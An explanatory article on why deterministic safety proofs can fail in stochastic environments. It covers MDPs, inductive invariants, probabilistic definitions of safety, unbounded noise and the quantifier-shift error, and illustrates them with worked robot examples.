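# Why a deterministic proof of a safety property can fail in stochastic environments

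## Deterministic and stochastic environments, and what a safety proof assumes

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that some specified bad thing will never happen in a system, such as a robot leaving its path or two trains occupying the same stretch of track. Computer scientists write such proofs for programs, control engineers for machines, and AI safety researchers for AI agents that choose their own actions. Many of these proofs cover only deterministic environments, in which a state and an action determine the next state. Most environments where people want to use a robot or an AI agent are stochastic, meaning that a state and an action determine only a probability distribution over next states. A proof written for a deterministic environment can fail in a stochastic one, usually because one of its steps holds only when each action has a single possible outcome.

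### States, actions and policies

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the starting state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It also has a reward function, which gives a numerical score that the agent tries to make large over time. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption loses no generality, because a modeller can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters.

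A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the agent has observed so far. In an MDP the agent observes the state, so a policy can be as simple as a table with one action for each state. A trajectory is the record of one run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. To get its probability, multiply the chance of the starting state by the chance of each action under the policy and the chance of each transition:

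p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

A deterministic environment is the special case in which each state-action pair leads to one next state with probability 1. If the starting state is also fixed and the policy never picks actions at random, every factor in the product is 0 or 1, so exactly one trajectory has probability 1.

For example, suppose a robot is walking along a ledge three tiles wide. Only its sideways position matters, so the state x is −1, 0 or 1 when the robot is on the left, middle or right tile. Any other whole number means that it has fallen off and cannot return. At each step the robot moves one tile forward and chooses an action u: −1 to drift left, 0 to go straight or 1 to drift right. On a still day, its next position is x + u. The robot starts in the middle. The straight policy always picks 0, and the centring policy picks −x, which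 returns the robot to the middle from either side.

### Proof by induction on steps

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defined a safety property as one that "states that something will not happen", as distinct from a liveness property, which states that something eventually will. For an MDP, the usual safety property is that no trajectory ever reaches a bad state. Control engineers often express the same idea using a safe set. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as safe if every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays there forever.

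Nobody can check infinitely many steps one by one, so the standard proof goes by induction. It needs a set of states I that meets three conditions, which *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) names as follows:

- initiation: every starting state is in I;
- consecution: every step from a state in I leads to a state in I;
- safety: I contains no bad state.

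If all three hold, the system starts in I and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches a bad state. On the ledge, the set I consists of tiles −1, 0 and 1. The robot starts on tile 0, and none of the three tiles is over the edge. Under the straight policy, the next position is x + 0 = x, which is in I whenever x is. Under the centring policy, it is x − x = 0, which is always in I. The robot therefore stays safe forever under either policy.

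Finding I is often the hard part. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes that the invariant, the condition that defines I, is usually stronger than the safety property itself. Suppose the robot needed a full step to stop drifting. If it were on the right tile and still drifting right, it would not yet have fallen, but no action could save it. The state would then have to include the drift, and that combination of tile and drift would have to be left out of I. Barrier functions turn the consecution condition into an inequality. They are non-negative on the safe states, and their change under control keeps the system in those states.

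### Randomness as an extra input

In a stochastic version of this environment, at each step a gust of wind pushes the robot one tile left with probability 1 in 100 and one tile right with probability 1 in 100; otherwise the air is still. The next position is x + u + w, where w is the push from the wind.

Any stochastic environment can be written as next state = f(state, action, noise), where f is a deterministic function and all the randomness is in the noise. Murphy describes this as standard practice in control theory and in the study of causality. Ng and Jordan (2013) give the construction in *PEGASUS*. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3. The noise is then a number p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and f returns the first state if p is at most 1/3 and the second otherwise. A similar construction works for any distribution. On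 the ledge, a draw below 0.01 can stand for a gust to the left, a draw above 0.99 for a gust to the right, and anything in between for still air.

A stochastic environment becomes deterministic if we make all the random draws before the run begins. The list of draws is the random seed. Ng and Jordan attach this list to the state, and each step uses up the first number remaining. To find a good policy, they draw a limited number of lists, try every candidate policy on the same lists, and look for the one with the highest average reward.

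Fixing the random seed makes a stochastic environment deterministic, but the policy still sees only the original state and none of the random numbers to come. The new environment is therefore partly hidden from the agent. A theorem about deterministic environments does not apply to it if the theorem assumes that the agent can foresee the result of each action.

The other feature is that f is not unique. In one possible wind, a draw below 0.01 pushes the robot left whatever it does. In another, the same draw pushes it left if it goes straight and right if it drifts, with the draws above 0.99 reversed to match. Each action has the same outcome probabilities in both, so both functions describe the same MDP. They differ only in which way the gust would have blown had the robot acted differently at that moment. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Look Back* that several such models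 can fit one MDP. An arbitrary choice among them does no harm for their purpose, which is estimating how to improve a policy, but it can change the conclusion of a proof that compares what happened with what would have happened.

Induction carries over easily to stochastic environments. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) defines an invariant of an MDP as a set that contains the starting states and is almost surely closed under transitions, meaning that from any state in the set, every action leads to another state in the set with probability 1. For a fixed policy, only the actions it picks need to be checked. The centring policy passes this test, since the next position is x − x + w = w, and w is always −1, 0 or 1. The straight policy fails because a gust to the right takes the robot from tile 1 to tile 2. With these probabilities, a robot that walks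 straight has about a 34 per cent chance of falling within 100 steps and a 99.7 per cent chance within 1,000.

In still air the two policies behave the same, because a robot that starts in the middle picks 0 at every step under either rule and so stays there. Both still-air proofs are correct, but neither shows that one of the policies is fragile.

### What a deterministic proof takes for granted

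In the straight policy's proof, the step that fails when there is wind is easy to find. In other proofs the failure is harder to find, because they rely on facts so obvious in a deterministic environment that authors rarely state them.

A deterministic safety proof assumes, among other things, that a policy has a single trajectory. "The state at step 50" is then one state, which the proof can represent with a symbol and reason about. When outcomes are random, the same phrase refers to a distribution over states. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, say that under uncertainty we must drop the idea that a sequence of decisions leads to one path. They treat the deterministic case as having a single scenario, their word for a full sequence of noise values.

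In a deterministic environment, running the same policy twice from the same start gives the same run. If two runs end differently, the policies must have differed, and the gap between the outcomes measures the effect of that difference. On the windy ledge, a robot that walks straight can arrive one day and fall the next, so comparing one run with another mixes the effect of the policy with luck.

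A deterministic proof can also assume that a fixed plan does as well as a policy that responds to the observed state. In a deterministic problem, the starting state and the time determine every later state, so a rule that responds to the observed state amounts to a schedule fixed in advance (*Time-Inconsistent Mean-Field Stochastic LQ Problem*, 2016). A result about the best sequence of actions therefore also applies to the best policy. Murphy gives a small stochastic example in which the best policy earns more than the best fixed plan. An agent makes two moves, each up or down. If it starts with down, it earns 20 whatever it does next. If it starts with up, it lands in one of two states with equal chance. In one state, up earns 30 and down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A fixed plan that starts with up earns 15 on average, so the best fixed plan starts with down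 and earns 20. An agent that sees which state it has landed in before its second move can start with up and earn 30 every time.

The last of these habits is treating a function of the average as the average of the function. This is correct when a quantity has only one possible value, because that value is its average. Suppose the wind on the ledge were much worse, with a gust at every step that pushes the robot two tiles left or right with equal chance. A robot that goes straight from the middle has an average next position of 0, the safest tile, but it is certain to fall. If we measure safety by the clearance 1 − |x|, which is zero or more exactly when the robot is on the ledge, the clearance at the average position is 1, while the average clearance is −1.

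By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function, one whose graph never bends upward, is at most the function's value at the average. If a concave function measures safety, any error from evaluating it at the average outcome makes the system look safer than it is. Cosner and colleagues build a correction for this error into their controllers.

### When the environment is not deterministic

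None of these failures refutes a deterministic theorem, because an environment with random outcomes does not meet the theorem's hypothesis. For example, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) states that a certain extra reward gives an AI agent no incentive to interfere with its surroundings "in a deterministic environment", and leaves the stochastic case to future work. If an agent gained by interfering in a stochastic environment, that would refute the broader claim that the reward removes the incentive in every environment, but the paper's proposition would still hold.

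The proof's failure doesn't mean that broader claim is false, either. The still-air proof for the centring policy relied on the next position always being 0. That is no longer true in wind, but the robot still stays on the ledge.

Often, though, the broader claim becomes false. "A robot that walks straight never falls" is false in wind. Cosner and colleagues note that a system exposed to noise with no upper limit leaves any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever, because a large enough disturbance eventually pushes it out in a single step. Claims that some safe policy exists can also become false. Doyen and De Lara study a system much like the windy ledge, except that the controller must move left or right at every step. Without noise, it can stay on the ledge forever by alternating between the middle and one side. Noise adds a chance, on every move out of the middle, that a push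 in the same direction takes the system over the edge, and no policy removes that chance.

A claim can also stay true in a weaker form that includes a probability and often a horizon, the number of steps the guarantee covers. Doyen and De Lara require the constraints to hold throughout the run at a chosen confidence level, such as 90 or 99 per cent. Cosner and colleagues bound the probability that the system leaves the safe set within a given number of steps. How useful such a guarantee is depends on the probability and the horizon. The robot that walks straight has about a 66 per cent chance of staying on the ledge for 100 steps, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance of staying on it for 1,000.

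A claim can also become ambiguous, so that it is neither true nor false until someone decides what it means. Take the claim that a robot under the centring policy ends up no farther from the middle than it would have been had it walked straight. Without wind, the claim is true, and "where it would have been" means one particular tile. In the original wind, with its rare one-tile gusts, the claim is true on average: after two steps the mean distance from the middle is 0.02 tiles under the centring policy and about 0.04 under the straight one. But it is false for some individual seeds. Suppose a gust blows left on the first step and another blows right on the second. The robot that walks straight is blown off the middle tile and then back onto it. The centring robot corrects for the first gust just as the second arrives, and ends on the right-hand tile. Krakovna and colleagues meet the same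 difficulty when they compare an agent's effects with those of a default such as doing nothing, because in a stochastic environment the outcome of doing nothing varies from run to run.

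## What "safe" can mean once outcomes are random

A safety claim about a single policy can also become ambiguous when outcomes are random. The same policy may produce some trajectories that stay in the safe set and others that leave it. Calling the policy safe then requires deciding what chance of leaving is acceptable, and over what period.

### Five meanings

Let C be the safe set, sₜ the state at step t, and T the horizon. A policy can be safe:

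- on every possible run: no trajectory that the environment allows ever leaves C;
- almost surely: P(sₜ is in C for every t) = 1;
- with probability at least 1 − d over the horizon: P(sₜ is in C for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − d;
- with probability at least 1 − d at each step: P(sₜ is in C) ≥ 1 − d, for each t from 0 to T taken separately;
- on average: the expected number of steps outside C, from 0 to T, is at most some limit c.

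Each condition implies the next, provided that c is at least d × (T + 1). In a deterministic environment each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so over the same horizon the first four conditions hold or fail together, and the fifth holds or fails with them if c is less than one step. Anyone who applies a deterministic theorem to a stochastic environment therefore has to choose a meaning of "safe", which the original proof did not require.

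*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven definitions of safety that researchers use for agents that learn by trial and error. One of the most popular limits the expected total of some safety cost, which means safety on average. This expected total has the same mathematical form as the expected reward, so existing algorithms can handle it with little change.

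The usual example of a property that holds almost surely but not on every possible run is that a coin tossed until it lands heads will eventually do so. The chance of still tossing after n throws is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so the game ends almost surely, yet an endless run of tails is possible. Ending is a liveness property, because it requires something to happen eventually. A safety property, by contrast, holds on every possible run if it holds almost surely, provided there are finitely many states. Any run that reaches a bad state does so in finitely many steps, and the probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is positive. The endless run of tails has probability zero only because it takes infinitely many tosses.

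*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves a broader result for teams of agents facing an opponent. If, for every tolerance above zero, the team has a strategy whose risk of ever failing is below it, then the team also has a strategy that never fails on any run. So if no strategy is perfectly safe, every strategy's risk over unlimited time stays at or above some fixed level greater than zero.

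For other kinds of goal, winning on every run, winning with probability 1 and winning with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can be three different things. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a player who must name the one card missing from a deck, and who may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired. Waiting until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability 1, though the same card could turn up forever. If the deck instead has an extra copy of one card, the player can only guess the card that has appeared most often. Longer sampling brings the chance of winning as close to 1 as the player likes, but never to 1.

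With continuous noise, even a safety property can hold almost surely and still fail on a possible run. Suppose a gust's strength is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and a robot falls only if the strength is exactly 1. A fall is then possible but has probability zero. For most purposes, the difference between holding almost surely and holding on every possible run doesn't matter.

The remaining gaps between definitions matter more. On the windy ledge, the robot that walks straight has about a 0.8 per cent chance of falling within 10 steps, so it is safe with probability at least 99 per cent over that horizon, but not almost surely. The horizon condition also differs from the per-step one. Suppose a car has a 0.001 chance of being over its lane line at each of 1,000 steps, independently of the other steps. It is safe with probability 99.9 per cent at each step, but most of its runs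 include a violation. This example depends on the car being able to return to its lane. A robot that falls off the ledge stays off, so the chance that it is on the ledge at step T is the same as the chance that it has not fallen by then.

Safety averaged over steps is weaker still. A machine that leaves its safe set only at step 500 of every 1,000-step run is safe for 99.9 per cent of the steps, but it is always unsafe at step 500. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) trains agents on this kind of average and notes that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole run.

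An average over runs can also hide a wide spread. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage each time it goes left, and it can stop by going right. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then stops, so every run does 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. Its average damage is also 5, but one run in six does no damage, and about 13 per cent of runs do more than 10 units.

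### How small risks add up

Suppose a system has a 0.001 chance of failing at each step, regardless of what happened earlier. Its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it fails in about 63 per cent of runs of that length. The chance of at least one failure is 9.5 per cent over 100 steps and 99.3 per cent over 5,000.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the steps are independent, or at least that the risk at the next step is the same after a run of steps without failure. Without that assumption, a 0.001 chance of failure at each step is compatible with very different chances of failure over the whole run. If one robot in a batch of 1,000 has a defect that makes it fail at every step, and the rest never fail, then a robot picked at random has a 0.001 chance of failing at any given step and the same chance of failing at all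 during the run. If instead a saboteur picks one step out of 1,000 at random and causes a failure there, each step still has a 0.001 chance of failure, but the run is certain to contain one.

The union bound covers all these cases: the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at the separate steps. For 1,000 steps at 0.001 the sum is 1, so the bound is no help, and the saboteur's case shows that no better bound holds without further assumptions. When the total risk is small, the union bound is only slightly stricter than an exact calculation for independent steps. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) uses the bound to keep the total risk over N steps below ε, by allowing a risk of at most ε/N at each step. For a total risk of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, the allowance is 0.00001 per step.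 Assuming independence would raise it by only half a per cent.

The sum in the union bound is also the expected number of steps outside the safe set. As Wachi and colleagues show, a policy with an expected number of violations of at most d is therefore safe over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − d. However, a high probability of safety does not guarantee a low expected number of violations. If a robot has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the safe set in each run and then stays outside for 500 steps, its expected number of violations is 5, although 99 per cent of its runs have none.

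The argument also holds only if every violation counts in full. Many learning algorithms discount later costs, multiplying a cost at step t by, say, 0.99ᵗ. A violation at step 1,000 then counts as about 0.00004 of a violation, so an agent that is certain to fail at that step can still meet a strict limit on its discounted cost.

If the probability of failing at each step, given no earlier failure, is a positive constant, failure is certain over unlimited time. To keep the union bound below ε forever, the risks have to shrink fast enough, for instance ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, ε/8 at the third and so on. Whether a controller can achieve this depends on the noise.

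### Noise without an upper limit

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a small example in which no controller can guarantee safety. At each step the controller picks a number, the environment adds noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sum is the next position. The safe set runs from −1 to 1. The controller's best choice is to aim for 0, but the position still falls outside the safe set about 32 per cent of the time. The chance of staying inside for 10 steps is about 2 per cent. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.2 lowers the risk to about 1 in 1.7 million per step, but not to zero, because normally distributed noise has no maximum size.

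The same reasoning applies to any bounded safe set when each step adds fresh noise from the same normal distribution. Wherever the controller aims, the chance that the next position lands outside the set is at least a fixed p > 0, which depends on the size of the set and the spread of the noise. The chance of staying inside for n steps is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. No controller can prevent this, because the noise arrives after the controller has acted. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) accordingly drops the requirement that the system stay in the safe set forever. Like much recent work, it bounds the K-step exit probability, the chance of leaving within K steps.

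An upper limit on the noise makes permanent safety possible but does not ensure it. No gust on the windy ledge moves the robot more than one tile, but a robot that walks straight still eventually falls with probability 1.

In continuous time, where a controller can react at every instant, permanent safety is sometimes possible even with unbounded noise, though in fewer cases than researchers had thought. A 2021 paper stated that a system stays safe forever with probability 1 if, on average, a barrier function h never falls faster than at a rate equal to its own value. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this with Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. In its counterexample, the safe set is the numbers from zero upwards, and h(x) = x. Brownian motion has no average drift, so it meets the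 condition. Yet if it starts at zero, it has a one-half chance of being below zero at any given later time.

The mistake was in an induction that moved from one crossing of a chosen level to the next, on the assumption that these crossings would eventually cover all of time. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely many times in any interval starting at that moment, however short, so the induction could take infinitely many steps without getting past the first crossing.

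So and colleagues then show that an average inward push of at least s²/(2h) keeps the system inside the boundary with probability 1, where s is the constant size of the noise and h is the system's distance from the boundary. A push that grows only like 1/√h is not enough to guarantee this. To meet the s²/(2h) condition exactly, a controller would need unlimited force near the boundary and would have to react without delay, which no real machine can do.

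### Certain but remote

An engineer might reply that a failure which is certain over unlimited time may be too distant to matter. There is a precise version of this reply for systems that have a restoring force. Picture the state as a point that slides towards the bottom of a basin, at a speed equal to the slope, while noise of size s shakes it. Let V be the height of the lowest point on the rim above the bottom. If the noise is small, the mean time before the point leaves the basin grows roughly as

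exp(2V/s²).

Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the proofs. To leave, the point has to move uphill against the slope, and the theory assigns each path an action that measures how strongly the noise must push the point to produce that path. The action is half the integral, over time, of the squared difference between the path's velocity and the velocity the slope alone would give. The chance of following a path closely is about exp(−action/s²). The path out with the smallest action is the ordinary slide to the bottom, run backwards. Along it the noise has to cancel the downhill motion and supply an equal motion uphill, which gives an action of 2V.

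The chance of escape within a fixed time is therefore about exp(−2V/s²). After a failed attempt, the point almost always drops back near the bottom and starts again, so the average number of attempts it needs is one divided by that chance. *Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior* (2026) uses the same formula for how long a system stays in one state.

With V = 1 and s = 0.5, the exponent is 8 and the formula gives about 3,000 units of time. With s = 0.25, the exponent is 32 and the formula gives about 7.9 × 10¹³. If the unit is one second, halving the noise lengthens the mean exit time from 50 minutes to about 2.5 million years. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula leaves out a factor that depends on how sharply the basin curves at the bottom and at the rim. In one dimension, with both curvatures equal to 1, that factor is about 6.

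Berglund also reports that, for small noise, the exit time follows an exponential distribution, so a system that has lasted a long time is no closer to failure than a new one. At s = 0.25, the chance of leaving within the first century is about 1 in 25,000, while at s = 0.5, the chance of leaving within the first 50 minutes is about 63 per cent. Both systems leave their basins with probability 1, so "safe forever with probability zero" describes both and is of little use to an engineer.

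The reply depends heavily on knowing the noise, however. If the true value of s is 0.275 rather than 0.25, a 10 per cent error, the 2.5 million years falls to about 10,000. The formula also assumes that the noise is made up of countless tiny pushes, so it does not cover a system that occasionally receives one push large enough to carry it over the rim.

### Guarantees over long and unlimited horizons

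Most probabilistic guarantees cover a finite horizon. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* that this case is more relevant in practice, since most real systems run for a limited time. They assume that an engineer knows how the system responds to a disturbance but not how likely each disturbance is, and has only a sample of past ones. Their procedure accepts or rejects a proposed safety certificate. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample, if the procedure accepts the certificate, the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

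In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) build the horizon condition into training by limiting the probability that a run leaves the safe set at any point before T. If a policy starts within this limit, then with high probability it exceeds the limit during training by at most the bias in the algorithm's estimates plus an error that shrinks as the number of trial runs grows. They used the algorithm to train a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the assumptions behind this guarantee.

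Guarantees over unlimited time need a further assumption about the noise. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) assumes that disturbances always lie within a known bounded range. It proves that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a smaller set that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of.

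On the windy ledge, for example, the three tiles form such a set under the centring policy, because no gust takes the robot off them. No group of tiles does under the straight policy, because from any tile, two gusts towards the nearest edge (either edge, from the middle) are enough to push the robot off. The chance of two such gusts in any two steps is at least 1 in 10,000, so the chance of surviving n pairs of steps is at most 0.9999ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

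Certifying permanent safety then becomes two smaller problems. The first is to find a robust invariant set, which requires knowing the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities. The second is to use the sample of past disturbances to bound the chance that the system reaches that set within a finite time without leaving the safe set on the way. Suppose the ledge leads after 100 steps into a walled courtyard. The robot that walks straight has about a 66 per cent chance of reaching the courtyard, and once inside it cannot fall, so its chance of staying safe forever is also about 66 per cent.

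*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for MDPs with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. The best achievable chance of staying safe forever equals the chance of reaching a state from which some policy is safe with probability 1. The paper computes this chance as an expected long-run average reward. The agent earns 1 for every safe step and 0 for every unsafe one, and after a single violation it remains in an unsafe state forever. A run that never fails therefore has a long-run average of 1, while a run that fails has a long-run average of 0, however late the failure comes. The expected average is then the probability of never failing. Safety on average and safety over the whole run coincide here because the model makes every failure permanent.

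## Why a safe action for every seed does not give one safe policy

Suppose a theorem shows that every deterministic environment of a certain kind has a safe policy. A tempting argument extends it to stochastic environments:

- Fixing the random seed, the list of all chance outcomes, turns a stochastic environment into a deterministic one.
- By the theorem, that deterministic environment has a safe policy, whatever the seed.
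- Every run of the stochastic environment has some seed.
- Therefore the stochastic environment has a safe policy.

The premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. The premises allow a different policy for each seed, while the conclusion needs a single policy that works for all of them. Writing ω for a seed and π for a policy, the premises give

for every ω there is a π such that π is safe under ω,

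and the conclusion is

there is a π such that, for every ω, π is safe under ω.

It is a mistake to infer that one policy is safe for every seed because each seed has a safe action. Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift. For example, every lock can have a key that opens it without any single key opening them all.

### Two doors

An agent has to go through one of two doors. A fair coin has been flipped where the agent cannot see it. The left door is deadly if the coin landed heads, and the right door is deadly if it landed tails. Each outcome is a seed, and each seed has a safe policy: "go right" for heads and "go left" for tails.

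Now take any policy that cannot see the coin, and let q be the probability that it picks the left door. The agent dies if it goes left on heads or right on tails, so its chance of dying is

½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½.

The q cancels out, so no policy is safe with probability above 1/2.

*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) analyses almost the same game. One player secretly chooses 0 or 1, and a second player wins by choosing the other number. The second player knows that a winning move exists but does not know which move it is. Philosophers call knowing that such a move exists *de dicto* knowledge, and knowing which move it is *de re* knowledge. Belardinelli notes that only *de re* knowledge guarantees that a player can carry out the strategy.

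Even when a safe policy exists, reasoning seed by seed can lead to an unsafe one. In an example from *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games*, road A leads to a pot of gold. Road B leads to a fork, where one branch has two pots of gold and the other has a bus that runs the traveller over. If the traveller knows which branch has the gold, road B is better in both cases. A traveller who doesn't know should take road A, yet solving the two cases separately and averaging the results still favours road B.

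Some game-playing programs reason in this way. They guess the hidden cards many times, solve each guess as if every player could see all the cards, and average the results. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) studies the resulting error, known as strategy fusion. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, the first player either leaves and scores −0.6, or secretly picks a move for the second player to answer. Playing is worth 0 on average, because the second player can only guess. A program that solves rock, paper and scissors separately assumes that the second player has the right answer to each, so it undervalues playing at −1 and leaves. The paper's method reduces the error by searching several moves ahead under the real limits on information before assuming that everyone can see everything.

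### What a policy can know

The argument overlooks that, by definition, a policy may use only what the agent has observed so far. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains, this limit applies even though an action's effects can depend on anything in the environment. Daryalal, Bodur and Luedtke call decisions that respect this limit nonanticipative. Similarly, logicians call a strategy uniform if it picks the same action in any two situations that the player cannot tell apart (*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, 2019). In the two-door example, "go right on heads, left on tails" is not uniform, so it is not a policy for that agent.

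How much of the gap remains depends on what the agent can find out before it acts. *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent's reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door and −1 for listening for a roar. If the roar seems to come from the correct door only half the time, listening is useless. Opening a door then gives an average reward of −45, and the best policy is to keep listening forever. If the agent always hears correctly, it can listen once and then open the door without the tiger.

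Between these extremes, listening makes a safe choice more likely but never certain. Suppose each roar seems to come from the correct door with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the agent listens until k more roars have seemed to come from one door than from the other. The door with fewer roars is safe with probability 0.8ᵏ / (0.8ᵏ + 0.2ᵏ), which is 80 per cent for k = 1, 94 per cent for k = 2 and 98.5 per cent for k = 3.

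An agent can also learn by trying, if it survives its mistakes. In an example from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), a reward lies at one of two places, and the agent does not know which. A policy that always goes to the same place earns about 1/2 on average. A policy with memory tries one place and then the other, and earns about 1. Memory doesn't help with a deadly door, because the agent can't try again after choosing wrong.

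Solving each seed separately does give an upper bound. As *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) explains, a planner that sees the chance outcomes in advance can make better choices than one that learns them along the way, so its average result is at least as good as any real policy's. For safety, this means that

the best policy's chance of staying safe ≤ the chance of drawing a seed for which some safe course of action exists.

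In the two-door example, the left side of the bound is 1/2 and the right side is 1. The bound can show that an environment is dangerous, but not that it is safe. For example, if 10 per cent of seeds, by probability, have no safe course of action, no policy is safe with probability above 90 per cent.

### When the proof carries over

The argument works if the same policy is safe for every seed. If a policy π uses only what the agent has observed so far, and π keeps the run in the safe set for every seed, then π is safe on every run of the stochastic environment.

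To prove this, take any run of the stochastic environment under π and use its chance outcomes w₀, w₁, w₂, … as the seed of a deterministic environment. Both runs start in the same state. If they have matched up to step t, the agent has observed the same things in both, so π picks the same action aₜ. The next state is f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ) in both, so the runs still match at step t + 1. By induction, they match at every step. The deterministic run never leaves the safe set, so the stochastic run doesn't either. If the starting state is random, or the policy picks some actions at random, those draws also go into the seed.

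The induction fails for a policy that takes the seed as input. Its action at step t could depend on random outcomes that have not yet occurred, so no agent could follow it in the stochastic environment.

The proof does not use the probabilities of the outcomes or assume that the outcomes are independent. In a weaker version, if π is safe for a set of seeds whose total probability is at least 1 − d, then π is safe with probability at least 1 − d.

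Whether a deterministic proof of this kind carries over unchanged depends on whether it uses one policy for all seeds and whether the agent could follow that policy without knowing the seed. On the windy ledge from earlier, where each gust pushes the robot at most one tile, one could prove that the robot can stay on by showing that, for any list of gusts, it can lean into each gust by exactly the right amount and never leave the middle tile. That proof does not carry over, because the robot has to move before it knows which way the gust will blow. A proof based on the centring policy does carry over, because that policy depends only on the robot's present position and keeps it within one tile of the middle for any list of gusts.

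The dependence on the seed can be harder to spot. "Take the shortest open route to the exit" sounds like one policy, but if doors jam at random, the shortest open route may depend on which doors will jam later.

Recorded data raises the same issue. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) deals with systems whose randomness comes from outside, so engineers can record and replay it. Running one policy on every recording shows how that policy would have done. Engineers can also work out the best decisions for each recording by looking at all of it, but there may be no policy that can match those decisions.

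The order of quantifiers does not explain every failure. The interference theorem of Krakovna and colleagues is about one policy fixed in advance, the baseline, so it is restricted to deterministic environments for a different reason. Seeds can still help redefine interference, too.

### Fixed plans and policies that react

A fixed plan is a policy whose actions don't depend on what the agent observes. In Murphy's two-move example, the best fixed plan earned less than a policy that reacted to a random outcome. A fixed plan can also be much less safe.

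A robot is on a narrow path shaped like a staircase seen from above, with a drop on both sides. Reaching the end takes ten moves, alternately one tile forward and one tile right. On each move there is a 5 per cent chance that the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. If the wheels never slip, the plan "forward, right, forward, right…" always works. If they can slip, the plan works only if all ten moves succeed, which has probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If any of the first nine moves fails, the robot makes the next turn one tile too soon and goes over the edge. If only the tenth fails, it stops one tile short.

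A robot can check its position before each move and repeat any move that failed. This policy needs no foresight. The robot never falls, whatever the seed, and it has a 99.7 per cent chance of reaching the end within 13 moves.

For every seed in which the robot eventually gets through, a fixed plan with extra moves in the right places also works. But no single fixed plan works for all of these seeds. A deterministic theorem about plans can therefore fail in a stochastic environment where a theorem about policies would still hold.

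*Physical AI* (2026) notes that fixed commands suit environments that are repeatable enough and manoeuvres too fast for a sensor to guide, but cannot correct errors that appear only after the movement begins. Feedback can correct these errors only if the robot detects them and responds in time. Checking the robot's position after a slip would not help if the slip had already thrown it over the edge.

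### Proofs against an adversary

The positive result is mainly used in worst-case proofs, which replace chance with an adversary. The engineer specifies a range of possible disturbances and looks for a policy that stays safe whichever ones the adversary chooses. If the real disturbances always lie within that range, the policy is safe on every run, however likely each disturbance is.

The order in which the controller and the disturbance act within each step matters. In *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023), the disturbance can react to the controller's present and past actions, but the controller does not know the present disturbance, so a proof cannot accidentally assume that it does. *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) likewise allows any disturbance of bounded size, whether random or from another system.

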